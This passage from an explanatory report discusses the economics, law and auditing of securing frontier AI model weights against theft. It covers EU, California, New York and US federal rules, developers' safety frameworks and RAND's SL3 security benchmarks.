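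People who quote the 37 per cent ceiling as a rule overstate how general it is. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every curve that met their assumptions, and Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* proved that it doesn't. Willemson started from threats that enough spending can remove completely, then adjusted the curve slightly so that it met every original assumption. He still found cases where the best spending approaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition on the curve's smoothness raised the figure to nearly 100 per cent. Fixed costs can also push total spending above 37 per cent, and frontier security has many of them, such as a shielded data centre, which can't be built in part.

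Gordon and Loeb also wrote that they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. The $377 million figure is therefore an illustration, and companies should not cite it as the most they owe the public. The $9.2 million figure fits the model's purpose better, but it leaves out the losses of nearly everyone the theft would hurt.

In Gordon and Loeb's constant-fraction family, a dollar of spending reduces the risk less when an asset is already very exposed, so a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable assets. In one numerical example, new spending is worthwhile only when an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10 and 70 per cent. Gordon and Loeb had in mind secrets such as a plan to sell part of a business, which so many people may know that protecting it isn't worth the money. A badly exposed copy of a model's weights may also cost too much to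 defend, but a company can delete the copy, an option Gordon and Loeb's analysis doesn't include.

### Why one copy of the weights is enough

Extra copies of model weights give thieves more chances to steal them but do not increase the damage, because a thief gains nothing by stealing the same weights again. Nuclear material is different because stolen amounts add up. A thief who takes 500 g of plutonium from each of four stores has 2 kg, enough for Category I.

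If each of n copies has a yearly chance p of theft, and the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.5 per cent, the chance of a loss is 2 per cent with four copies and 18 per cent with 40. With the $20.5 billion loss from the earlier example, deleting 36 of the 40 copies would reduce the expected loss by about $3.3 billion a year. Few other precautions could save as much, and deletion costs almost nothing.

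The formula assumes that the risks to different copies are independent, which is rarely true in real systems. Forty copies may all sit behind the same login software. Suppose each copy's 0.5 per cent risk consists of a 0.4 per cent chance that attackers find a flaw in that software, which would open every copy at once, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a theft that affects only that copy. The chance of losing at least one of 40 copies is then 4.3 per cent, much less than the 18 per cent the formula gives. With four copies, it is 0.8 per cent. Fixing the shared flaw while keeping all 40 copies would lower the risk only to 3.9 per cent, so deleting 36 copies helps far more. Once four are left, fixing the flaw halves the remaining risk, to 0.4 per cent.

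An assessor can also make the opposite mistake of examining each copy for its own weaknesses and overlooking the software the copies share. If the 0.5 per cent estimate for each copy leaves out a 5 per cent chance of a common flaw, the true risk is about 7 per cent for four copies and 22 per cent for 40. Deleting copies cannot bring the risk below 5 per cent while any copy remains. The inventory should therefore record which copies depend on the same software, administrators and keys.

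Some copies are also better protected than others. If four copies each carry a 0.1 per cent risk and a forgotten fifth carries a 5 per cent risk, the total is 5.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the forgotten copy. Strengthening the other four would achieve little until someone dealt with the fifth.

Splitting a million personal records among ten separately protected databases limits a single breach to 100,000 records. If each database is as likely to be breached as the original, the average number of stolen records stays the same, but losing all million becomes much less likely. Splitting could also help protect stored weights. If a company keeps half of the file in each of two independent vaults, and each vault has a 0.5 per cent annual risk of theft, the chance of losing both halves in the same year is 0.0025 per cent. This protection ends when the company combines the halves to run the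 model.

### Objections to proportionality

Nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate how much to spend on protection. Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure reveals how likely an attack is or how likely it is to succeed, and Mitch and colleagues note that AI has few past cases linking a private company's security lapse to serious public harm. A calculation with invented inputs can make a guess look like a measurement, and a company that supplies its own inputs can adjust them until they justify the budget it wanted.

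An assessor can often avoid the problem by asking how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example, the $100 million precaution pays for itself if it cuts the yearly risk by 0.49 percentage points, so the decision is the same whether the true reduction is four points or two. The precaution would still break even if outsiders' losses were $2 billion rather than the estimated $20 billion. Hand put no figures into his formula when he applied it to a crowded wartime harbour, where the precaution was clearly cheap and the danger clear enough.

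This reply works only for lopsided cases, not for close ones such as the $300 million step that would save $102.5 million. In close cases, the reviewer should ask for a range and the reasons for it, preferably written down before anyone has priced the options. The estimates also go out of date. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who must evaluate and approve them first, so last year's estimate of 5 per cent may be too low this year.

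Catastrophes are harder to handle because a small chance of an enormous loss can dominate the average. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a theft would cause $2 trillion of damage to others instead of $20 billion, the average loss per theft, including the firm's, rises to about $60 billion. The $300 million step then saves $300.5 million, just more than it costs. The decision now depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 3 per cent, which no test of a model can establish. Averages may also be the wrong measure. Gordon and Loeb accept that risk-neutrality becomes unrealistic for immense losses, and that a risk-averse decision-maker would spend more.

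It is better to set a minimum level of protection based on a written scenario and the attacker it involves. The board would then use costs and benefits to find the cheapest way of reaching that minimum and to judge anything beyond it. Nuclear regulation works somewhat like this, since a site with 2 kg of plutonium must meet the Category I rules without first estimating the odds of theft. Cost still matters, though. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities at SL5, RAND's highest level, would cost tens of billions of dollars. If one cost $30 billion, spread over ten years, and eliminated a 5 per cent yearly risk of theft, it would pay for itself only if a theft did more than $60 billion of damage on average, or if several developers shared the facility. Nevo proposes government-owned facilities run in partnership with industry, which would make sharing easier.

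Critics also say that strict security would slow research. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could help foreign competitors, such as those in China, that don't face similar ones. Nevo answers that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Developing the tools need not delay any researcher, so this is a good argument for funding them. But research may still slow once a company uses them and its staff can no longer open the weights from their laptops.

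B should include the cost of that delay as well as the money spent. If each month of lost lead costs the firm $50 million, the $100 million precaution would have to slow it by more than 14 months before the total cost exceeded the $820 million saving. This overstates the cost to society, because some of the lost sales go to competitors. Common rules would reduce the disadvantage among domestic firms, but not against foreign ones. A theft could also erase the firm's entire lead over a foreign competitor at once.

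Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees told earlier researchers that US rules for handling classified information and defence data kept them out of government contracting, according to Mitch and colleagues. Flexible rules, which let a company choose its own measures but require it to justify them in a risk assessment, don't always help. Small healthcare providers struggled to write these assessments because they lacked the experts. A fixed checklist is easier to follow but may require a fence around an entire university campus when the dangerous chemicals are in one building.

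Mitch and colleagues define proportionality as matching requirements to an organisation's risk and to its capacity. The two can conflict, because a 30-person start-up may hold a model as dangerous as a 5,000-person company's. The risk should determine how strong the protection must be, and the firm's size should affect only how it reaches that level and how much help it receives. When the US government could not relax its requirements for small defence contractors, it offered them free advice and training. A start-up could also rent space in a data centre that already meets the required level. If it cannot afford that, it can build its product on another company's model through an API, without holding dangerous weights itself.

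## What laws and company commitments require

As of December 2026, no law written for frontier AI requires a particular level on RAND's security scale. The European Union, California and New York require developers to choose their own protections and document them, while the US federal government runs a voluntary scheme.

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US executive order |
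|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2, 2025; enforcement a year later | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | June 2, 2026; voluntary |
| Assets | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Models that developers show the government |
| Standard of care | "Adequate" protection, against attackers the developer specifies | The developer's own published framework | The developer's own published framework | Terms not public |
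| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 5 days under the Code | 15 days, only if someone dies or is hurt | 72 hours, only if someone dies or is hurt | None in the order |

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act applies its security duty to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety or society as a whole. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act's *Article 55* requires the provider to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models had to comply from August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now fine providers that break the rules, whether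 intentionally or through negligence.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention training data. Recital 115, an explanatory passage that guides courts but creates no duty, lists securing datasets and algorithms as one way to protect the model. A regulator could therefore object to an unguarded training set if tampering with it would endanger the model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation separately protects personal records in the set. It requires security appropriate to the risk and, for most breaches, a report to the authorities within 72 hours.

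Providers can show that they meet Article 55 by following a code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The relevant chapter is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with Article 55. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art".

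A signatory must write a Security Goal that states which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon do. States count only if the company expects them to attack, but a developer whose model can break into well-defended networks would struggle to argue that no state wants it.

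Some of the Code's measures are quite specific. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from an association of security professionals, describes several that protect unreleased models:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights
- a block on copying weights to devices the company does not manage
- protection for weights in transit, in storage and in temporary files
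- limits on who may enter data centres, with inspections for unauthorised people and devices

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers retired models too.

The Code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption is hard to apply to a model that writes worse than a downloadable one but is better at finding software flaws. A company should claim it only if the downloadable model outperforms its own in every dangerous ability.

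By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain the developer's Security Goal, every security measure, the reasons those measures meet the goal, and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. Developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The AI Office can therefore compare a developer's Security Goal with its security measures, which outsiders usually cannot do.

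Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code explicitly counts the exfiltration of weights as such a breach, so a signatory has to report a theft even if nobody has yet misused the model.

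### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main security provision applies only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks and what it does to keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

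SB 53 sets no minimum strength for security measures. A company can comply by promising little and doing it, but risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it promises more than it delivers. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The law limits this by forbidding a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may redact its framework to protect its cybersecurity, but it must keep the removed text for five years, so an investigator knows that a complete copy should exist.

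Neither California nor New York defines "unreleased". It most naturally means weights that the developer has not published for download, since thieves would gain as much from a closed model already on sale as from one that isn't. But a company could argue that it released a model when it started selling access to it, in which case the provision would not cover its main product. A careful developer will apply the same practices to every closed model. The security provision also doesn't cover training data. A start-up with revenue under $500 million doesn't need a framework, although it still has to report critical safety incidents.

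The largest gap is in the definition of those incidents, which includes unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a developer discovers on March 10 that someone has copied its best model, and nobody has been hurt. The EU's Code requires it to report the theft by March 15, but California requires no incident report. If the developer learns on June 10 that criminals used the stolen model in an attack that killed a hospital patient, it must tell California's Office of Emergency Services by June 25. That is three and a half months after it discovered the theft, when the authorities would already have lost their best chance to trace the copy.

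A developer must report an event within 24 hours if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also collects some information before anyone is hurt. Large developers use the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

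New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

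New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same definition of a critical safety incident. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles security, whereas California requires only a description of the company's approach. New York also gives developers less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. In the hospital example, the report would be due by June 13.

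A large developer must also file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, naming its owners and contacts. That office can make further reporting rules, so it may be able to require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody. Companies that break the law or their own frameworks face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones.

### The federal order of June 2026

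On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets up a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) reports that the period was previously 90 days.

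The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access. It does not require a company to protect its weights on its own machines or to report their theft, and it rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing. Elsewhere, the order tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter some thieves, but it sets no security standard for the companies they target.

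Officials finished the detailed framework by August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only the companies that take part will see it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that the companies at the White House briefing agreed to this arrangement, but the public doesn't know which models the framework covers. A participating company may have accepted real security obligations, and an outside auditor should ask whether it has, because the auditor can't judge the company against obligations it can't see.

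A broader federal law could replace parts of the state statutes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's separate standard conflicts with the Trump administration's push for one national law.

### Reasonable security in consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has policed data security for more than two decades under a 1914 law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives people if it promises security that it does not provide. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC calls the resulting standard reasonable security. In 2014 the agency said that what counts as reasonable depends on how sensitive and extensive a company's data is, how large and complex its business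 is, and what better security tools would cost. It added that a breach does not by itself prove that a company broke the law.

*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) shows how the standard works. Hackers broke into the hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit replied that the unfairness test is a cost-benefit analysis, much like Hand's comparison in the barge case. The court added that Wyndham could have foreseen that a court might find its precautions too weak, especially after the second intrusion.

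An order to adopt reasonable security can be too vague to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an employee of a medical laboratory had installed file-sharing software that exposed 9,300 patients' details. The FTC ordered the laboratory to adopt a reasonable security programme. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether LabMD's security had been unfair, but threw out the order because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order against an AI developer should therefore name specific controls, such as deleting unlisted copies.

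The FTC's standard suits training data with personal records, because the people described in them can suffer fraud and cannot inspect the company's systems. It is less clear how the standard would apply to weights. Their theft may not hurt any consumer for months, and the eventual victims of an attack may have no connection to the company. A deception case would be simpler, because the FTC would only need to show that the company misled customers about its security in a way that mattered to them.

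### Reasonable measures to keep a secret

Trade secret law also contains a security standard. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of information can sue someone who steals it only if the information is valuable because it is secret and the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Weights, expert-written examples and training recipes can all qualify as trade secrets. A careless owner may lose the right to sue the thief but pays no fine, because the Act creates no duty to the public.

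Courts do not expect perfect secrecy. In 1969 photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in 1970 that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the building site to keep its trade secret protection. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had kept its drawings in a vault but sent copies to outside suppliers and did not always get them back. Judge Richard Posner wrote that whether its precautions were reasonable depended on the costs and benefits of doing more, and sent the case to trial.

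These trade secret cases weigh the owner's costs against the owner's benefits. In the earlier example, where a theft costs the developer $500 million and everyone else $20 billion, a trade secret case would mainly concern the developer's $500 million. Measures that preserve a developer's right to sue a former employee may therefore fall far short of what the public needs. Failing to meet even this standard is strong evidence of poor security. A developer could fail it by leaving an unprotected copy of the weights on a contractor's server.

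Trade secret law also gives little protection against distillation. The 2016 Act allows reverse engineering, and a competitor can argue that learning from a model's answers counts as reverse engineering. Developers therefore rely heavily on contract terms that forbid customers to train competing models.

### Why industry custom is not a defence

A developer accused of negligence may argue that its competitors were no more careful. Judge Learned Hand considered this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of them off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because their masters had received weather forecasts by radio. Neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working receiver.

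Tug owners had not generally adopted radios, though some tugs carried them. Judge Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that reasonable care is usually what careful people in the trade do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and with one the masters would have known to seek shelter. The case is therefore strongest against a developer that omits a cheap control that would probably have stopped the theft, such as deleting forgotten copies or requiring two people to approve an export of weights. It gives much less support to the argument that every company should already have spent tens of billions of dollars on an SL5 facility.

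Industry custom is still useful evidence, because a company that does less than its rivals will find it hard to claim that the missing precaution was impractical. But someone hurt by a stolen model would also have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and that the precaution would have prevented the harm. The developer would blame the thief. A court might reject the claim on any of these grounds.

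The state laws also leave open whether following industry consensus is enough. Both require a large developer's framework to explain how the company incorporates "industry consensus best practices", which could encourage companies to treat those practices as sufficient. But New York's act leaves every duty under other laws in place, so a developer that follows its framework perfectly can still lose a negligence case if the framework was too weak.

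### What five companies have promised

The leading developers wrote their first frameworks before any of these laws applied. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares five developers' frameworks with the EU's Code. The table shows what developers promised about security in the listed versions, all from 2025. ASL-3 is one of the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic uses to group safeguards.

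| Company and version | Trigger | Attacker named | Level promised | If the level is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2, May 2025 (replaced February 2026) | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making weapons of mass destruction, or ability to do a junior AI researcher's job | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders; excludes states' targeted attacks | ASL-3: "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights | Interim measures, then a pause in training more capable models |
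| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | No grade of attacker as a target | Listed controls and independent audits for High; none specified for Critical | Halt further development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0, September 2025 | A "critical capability level" | RAND's grades, through its security levels | Recommended RAND levels, from SL2 up to SL4 for automated AI research | No firm promise to halt |
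| Meta, 1.1, July 2025 | A model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | None | At the top tier, access for a small number of experts only | Stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | None; applies generally | A motivated non-state actor | "Appropriate" security standards | May temporarily shut the system down |

Companies can change these documents at any time, so a reviewer should use the version in force on the day of the event. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

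Two of the promises in the table depended on what competitors did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, points to "marginal risk" clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. It quotes Anthropic's reasoning that, if another company had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small, so it might lower its requirements. This is partly right, since a second theft adds less harm than the first. But the clause can apply when a rival's model is poorly guarded even if nobody has stolen it, and criminals gain nothing from a model that hasn't been stolen. If each company lowered its security because another had done so, the whole industry could end up with poor security, like the tugs without radios.

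Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, but drops the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. In November, critics cited the change in a public statement that called the company unsafe, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The company's argument is stronger for releasing a product than for guarding weights, because if a developer trains a more capable model without adequate security, a thief may get that model too.

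After the revision, Anthropic still has some duty to stop under the EU's Code. The Code's signatories have promised to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks, including the risk of theft, acceptable. The European Commission lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the company has to justify the result to the AI Office.

Under California's SB 53, the legal effect of a policy change depends on which document the company uses as its framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose in December 2025. Breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary scaling policy may therefore not violate SB 53, although a false public statement about catastrophic risk could. An auditor should first ask for the document the company treats as binding.

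### How the frameworks score

The SaferAI study, published in December 2025, compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, where 0 meant that the framework did not mention the subject and 50 meant decent information with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three areas and another scored governance, and two more then checked that the scores were consistent. Each company's total was a weighted average of its scores.

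Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Among the kinds of safeguard, scores varied most for descriptions of what the study calls "containment", meaning security measures against theft and against a model copying itself out. Amazon scored 74 per cent, Microsoft 49, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, and Meta 10. xAI and the Korean company Naver scored zero. In its framework, Amazon describes its security systems over nearly three pages and names its encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had implemented appropriate standards.

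An auditor needs to know both a company's security target and how the company will reach it, but a company may describe one much better than the other. Meta scored 75 per cent for stating how secure its models must be at each level of danger, but 10 per cent for describing its measures. OpenAI scored 10 per cent for its target and 40 per cent for its measures. Companies gave even less evidence that their measures work. Amazon scored highest for showing that its measures meet their target, at 50 per cent, partly because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of them. No company scored above 25 per cent for outside verification of its measures.

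These scores measure what a company has written down, not whether its staff follow it, so a company with excellent security but a short framework would score badly. According to the study, xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had committed to publish. The scores also reflect only whether a framework covers a subject, not whether the measures are any good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall and received the highest score, 90 per cent, for its security targets. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

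The comparison between companies is more useful to a court than the totals. The researchers calculated that a framework combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54 per cent, three times the median. In a negligence case, a developer that omitted one of the practices in that combined framework would have to explain why it could not make a public promise that a competitor had made.

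## Checking the protection of model weights

A company's framework describes what it intends to do about security. To find out whether the company has done it, an auditor has to examine storage systems, access lists and logs, and compare them with a description of good protection. For model weights, that description still comes mainly from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report's lists of controls rest on expert judgement, so an auditor should know how the researchers gathered that judgement and how far to trust it.

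### How the benchmarks came about

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six handled information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers first listed attack vectors, the distinct routes by which an attacker could move towards the weights. They kept a vector if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. That left 38 vectors in nine categories:

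- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system, for instance through a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual ways of reaching data or networks, including isolated ones
- physical access to equipment
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which means recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people

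The experts then estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection. They scored each chance from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. In one example from RAND (2024), an amateur would manage to find and exploit a flaw in a model's machine-learning software less than 20 per cent of the time, and a top state more than 80 per cent of the time. The scores measure the chance that an attack brings the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance that the attacker steals them.

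The scores are rough averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The researchers set aside an expert's view only when known cases contradicted it.

RAND assigned controls to levels largely on the basis of these scores. A measure against a vector belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, which helps explain why a programme against insiders first appears at SL3. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly so that if one measure failed, another would still work.

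The cut-off leaves a gap for attackers who keep trying. An attack with a 15 per cent chance of success scores 1, so it may not lead to any control at that level. Yet ten independent attempts would have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. If an attack is easy to repeat, the auditor should also consider the controls one level up.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts gave similar estimates for ordinary hacking. They differed much more about physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, spying through human sources, and what the strongest attackers can do. Most agreed that nobody really knew the answer for attacks specific to AI.

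Two of the disagreements among experts affect almost any check of weight security. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people are allowed to read them, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters called these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping thieves.

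The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which ones mattered most. An auditor therefore can't use the lists to rank failures by seriousness.

RAND chose not to call the benchmarks a compliance standard because systems differ, the field changes quickly, and specialists dispute how to tell whether a real system meets a given level. A detailed list of requirements can also distract a security team from its own company's weak points. But when companies define their own requirements, they can reach very different ideas of good security, which is a problem if the public bears much of the loss. The benchmarks are a compromise between the two approaches.

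If a control is missing, the assessor should therefore ask whether the company has achieved the same goal in another way, and the company should be able to show how. Strength in one category should not excuse a gap in another, because an attacker can reach the weights through a single weak category. Excellent software security, for example, does not protect against a bribed employee. An average score across the categories would also be misleading, because it would hide the weakest one.

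### The SL3 standard of August 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is a more formal framework of 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors. It estimates that a company can introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months. On that schedule, a developer that started on the day of publication would finish by late August 2027 at the latest. The standard is not law, but after that date lack of time would no longer justify a developer's failure to reach SL3.

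In 2024 RAND recommended seven urgent measures to developers, including storing the weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access. None was widely used at the time, although RAND thought companies could introduce all of them within a year.

The 262 controls are adapted from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of its entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The entry on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which ones. Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 draft uses the same catalogue, tell companies to emphasise operations on the weights and their encryption keys. A company could instead write "changes to payroll" and satisfy the entry without protecting its model, so the auditor has to read what the company put in each blank.

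Counting completed controls can also mislead. A company that has completed 260 of the 262 controls is 99 per cent compliant, but an attacker could still steal its weights from a forgotten copy that one of the two missing controls would have uncovered.

The figures in the checks below come from the 2024 benchmark for SL3. They help an auditor judge whether a control is strong enough, and the 2026 standard helps identify missing controls.

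### Where the copies are and who can read them

The check begins with the inventory of copies of the weights. At SL3, weights should be in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and no researcher acting alone should be able to make another copy. Machines that hold the weights or their keys should not run less secure software or share hardware with a cloud provider's other customers.

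The auditor should compare the inventory with records that the company did not prepare for the audit, such as a scan of all storage for very large files and the key-management system's log of which machines have decrypted weights. If a machine is in the log but not in the inventory, somebody has an undeclared copy. The auditor can also give an ordinary researcher a dummy file stored under the same rules as the weights and watch the researcher try to copy it.

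Every path from a public area to the machines should pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. RAND suggests searching the premises for intruders every hour and for unauthorised devices every month. The company should have door logs and search reports as evidence that it follows these practices. If a year of reports all use the same words, the searches may not have been done properly.

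The next thing to check is the list of people who can read the weights. The SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. No outside service may have access, and all permissions should expire. These numbers are a compromise between experts who disagreed, so a company with 110 people in the largest group has not necessarily failed, but one with 2,000 has.

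A guide from RAND recommends role-based access, in which a person's job determines what they may open. This works badly if the roles are too broad. A role called "research", for example, might cover half the company. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of everyone with access, taken from the live system that day. The list must include software accounts, including any that AI agents use, and administrators who could grant themselves access. The auditor can compare it with the personnel department's list of leavers in a few minutes. An active account belonging to someone who left months ago shows that nobody is reviewing permissions.

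### Using the weights without copying them

Most people who work with a model need its answers or want to adjust its behaviour, and they can do either without having the weights file. The SL3 benchmark gives three ways to let them work without being able to take the file, and every route to every copy of the weights must use at least one.

The simplest way to limit access to the weights is to let people use them only through a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. A customer sends text and gets text back, while a researcher might have separate functions for fine-tuning. The company can also let researchers run any code on a protected server but restrict how much data leaves it. For the most flexible work, a researcher can use a computer in a closed room with no outside connections, where staff make sure nobody carries a storage device in or out.

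The auditor should ask for a list of every program that opens the weights, then match each program to one of the three methods. Research tools are the most likely to fail. RAND noted in 2024 that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gave users full access to the weights. For each reviewed function, the company should have a record of who reviewed it and when its code last changed. If the code changed after the review, the approval no longer applies. The review also has to consider how much a user could learn from many requests, because a function that is harmless when used once may not be harmless when used a million times.

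### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. At 1 megabyte per second, sending two terabytes takes about 23 days. Compression shortens this, and RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

The table applies the example limits in the 2024 benchmarks to a 2-terabyte model.

| Limit | Most data out in a year | Time to send 2 terabytes |
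|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second, for comparison | 31.5 terabytes | 23 days |
| SL3, for staff running their own code: 1% of the weights a year | 20 gigabytes | 100 years |
| SL4, for all continuous connections: 5% of the weights a year | 100 gigabytes | 20 years |
| SL5, for everything leaving an isolated network: 50 gigabytes a month | 600 gigabytes | 3 years and 4 months |

The SL5 figure covers documents and storage devices as well as network traffic, and several people must review and approve each transfer, so it is less generous than it looks. SL5 also includes every SL4 control, so the 5 per cent limit still applies to continuous connections.

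A limit of 1 megabyte per second helps only a company that would notice the theft within 23 days. If the company took ten days to notice, the thief would already have 864 gigabytes, or 43 per cent of the file. RAND warns that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A limit that stretches the theft over decades protects even a company that notices nothing. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

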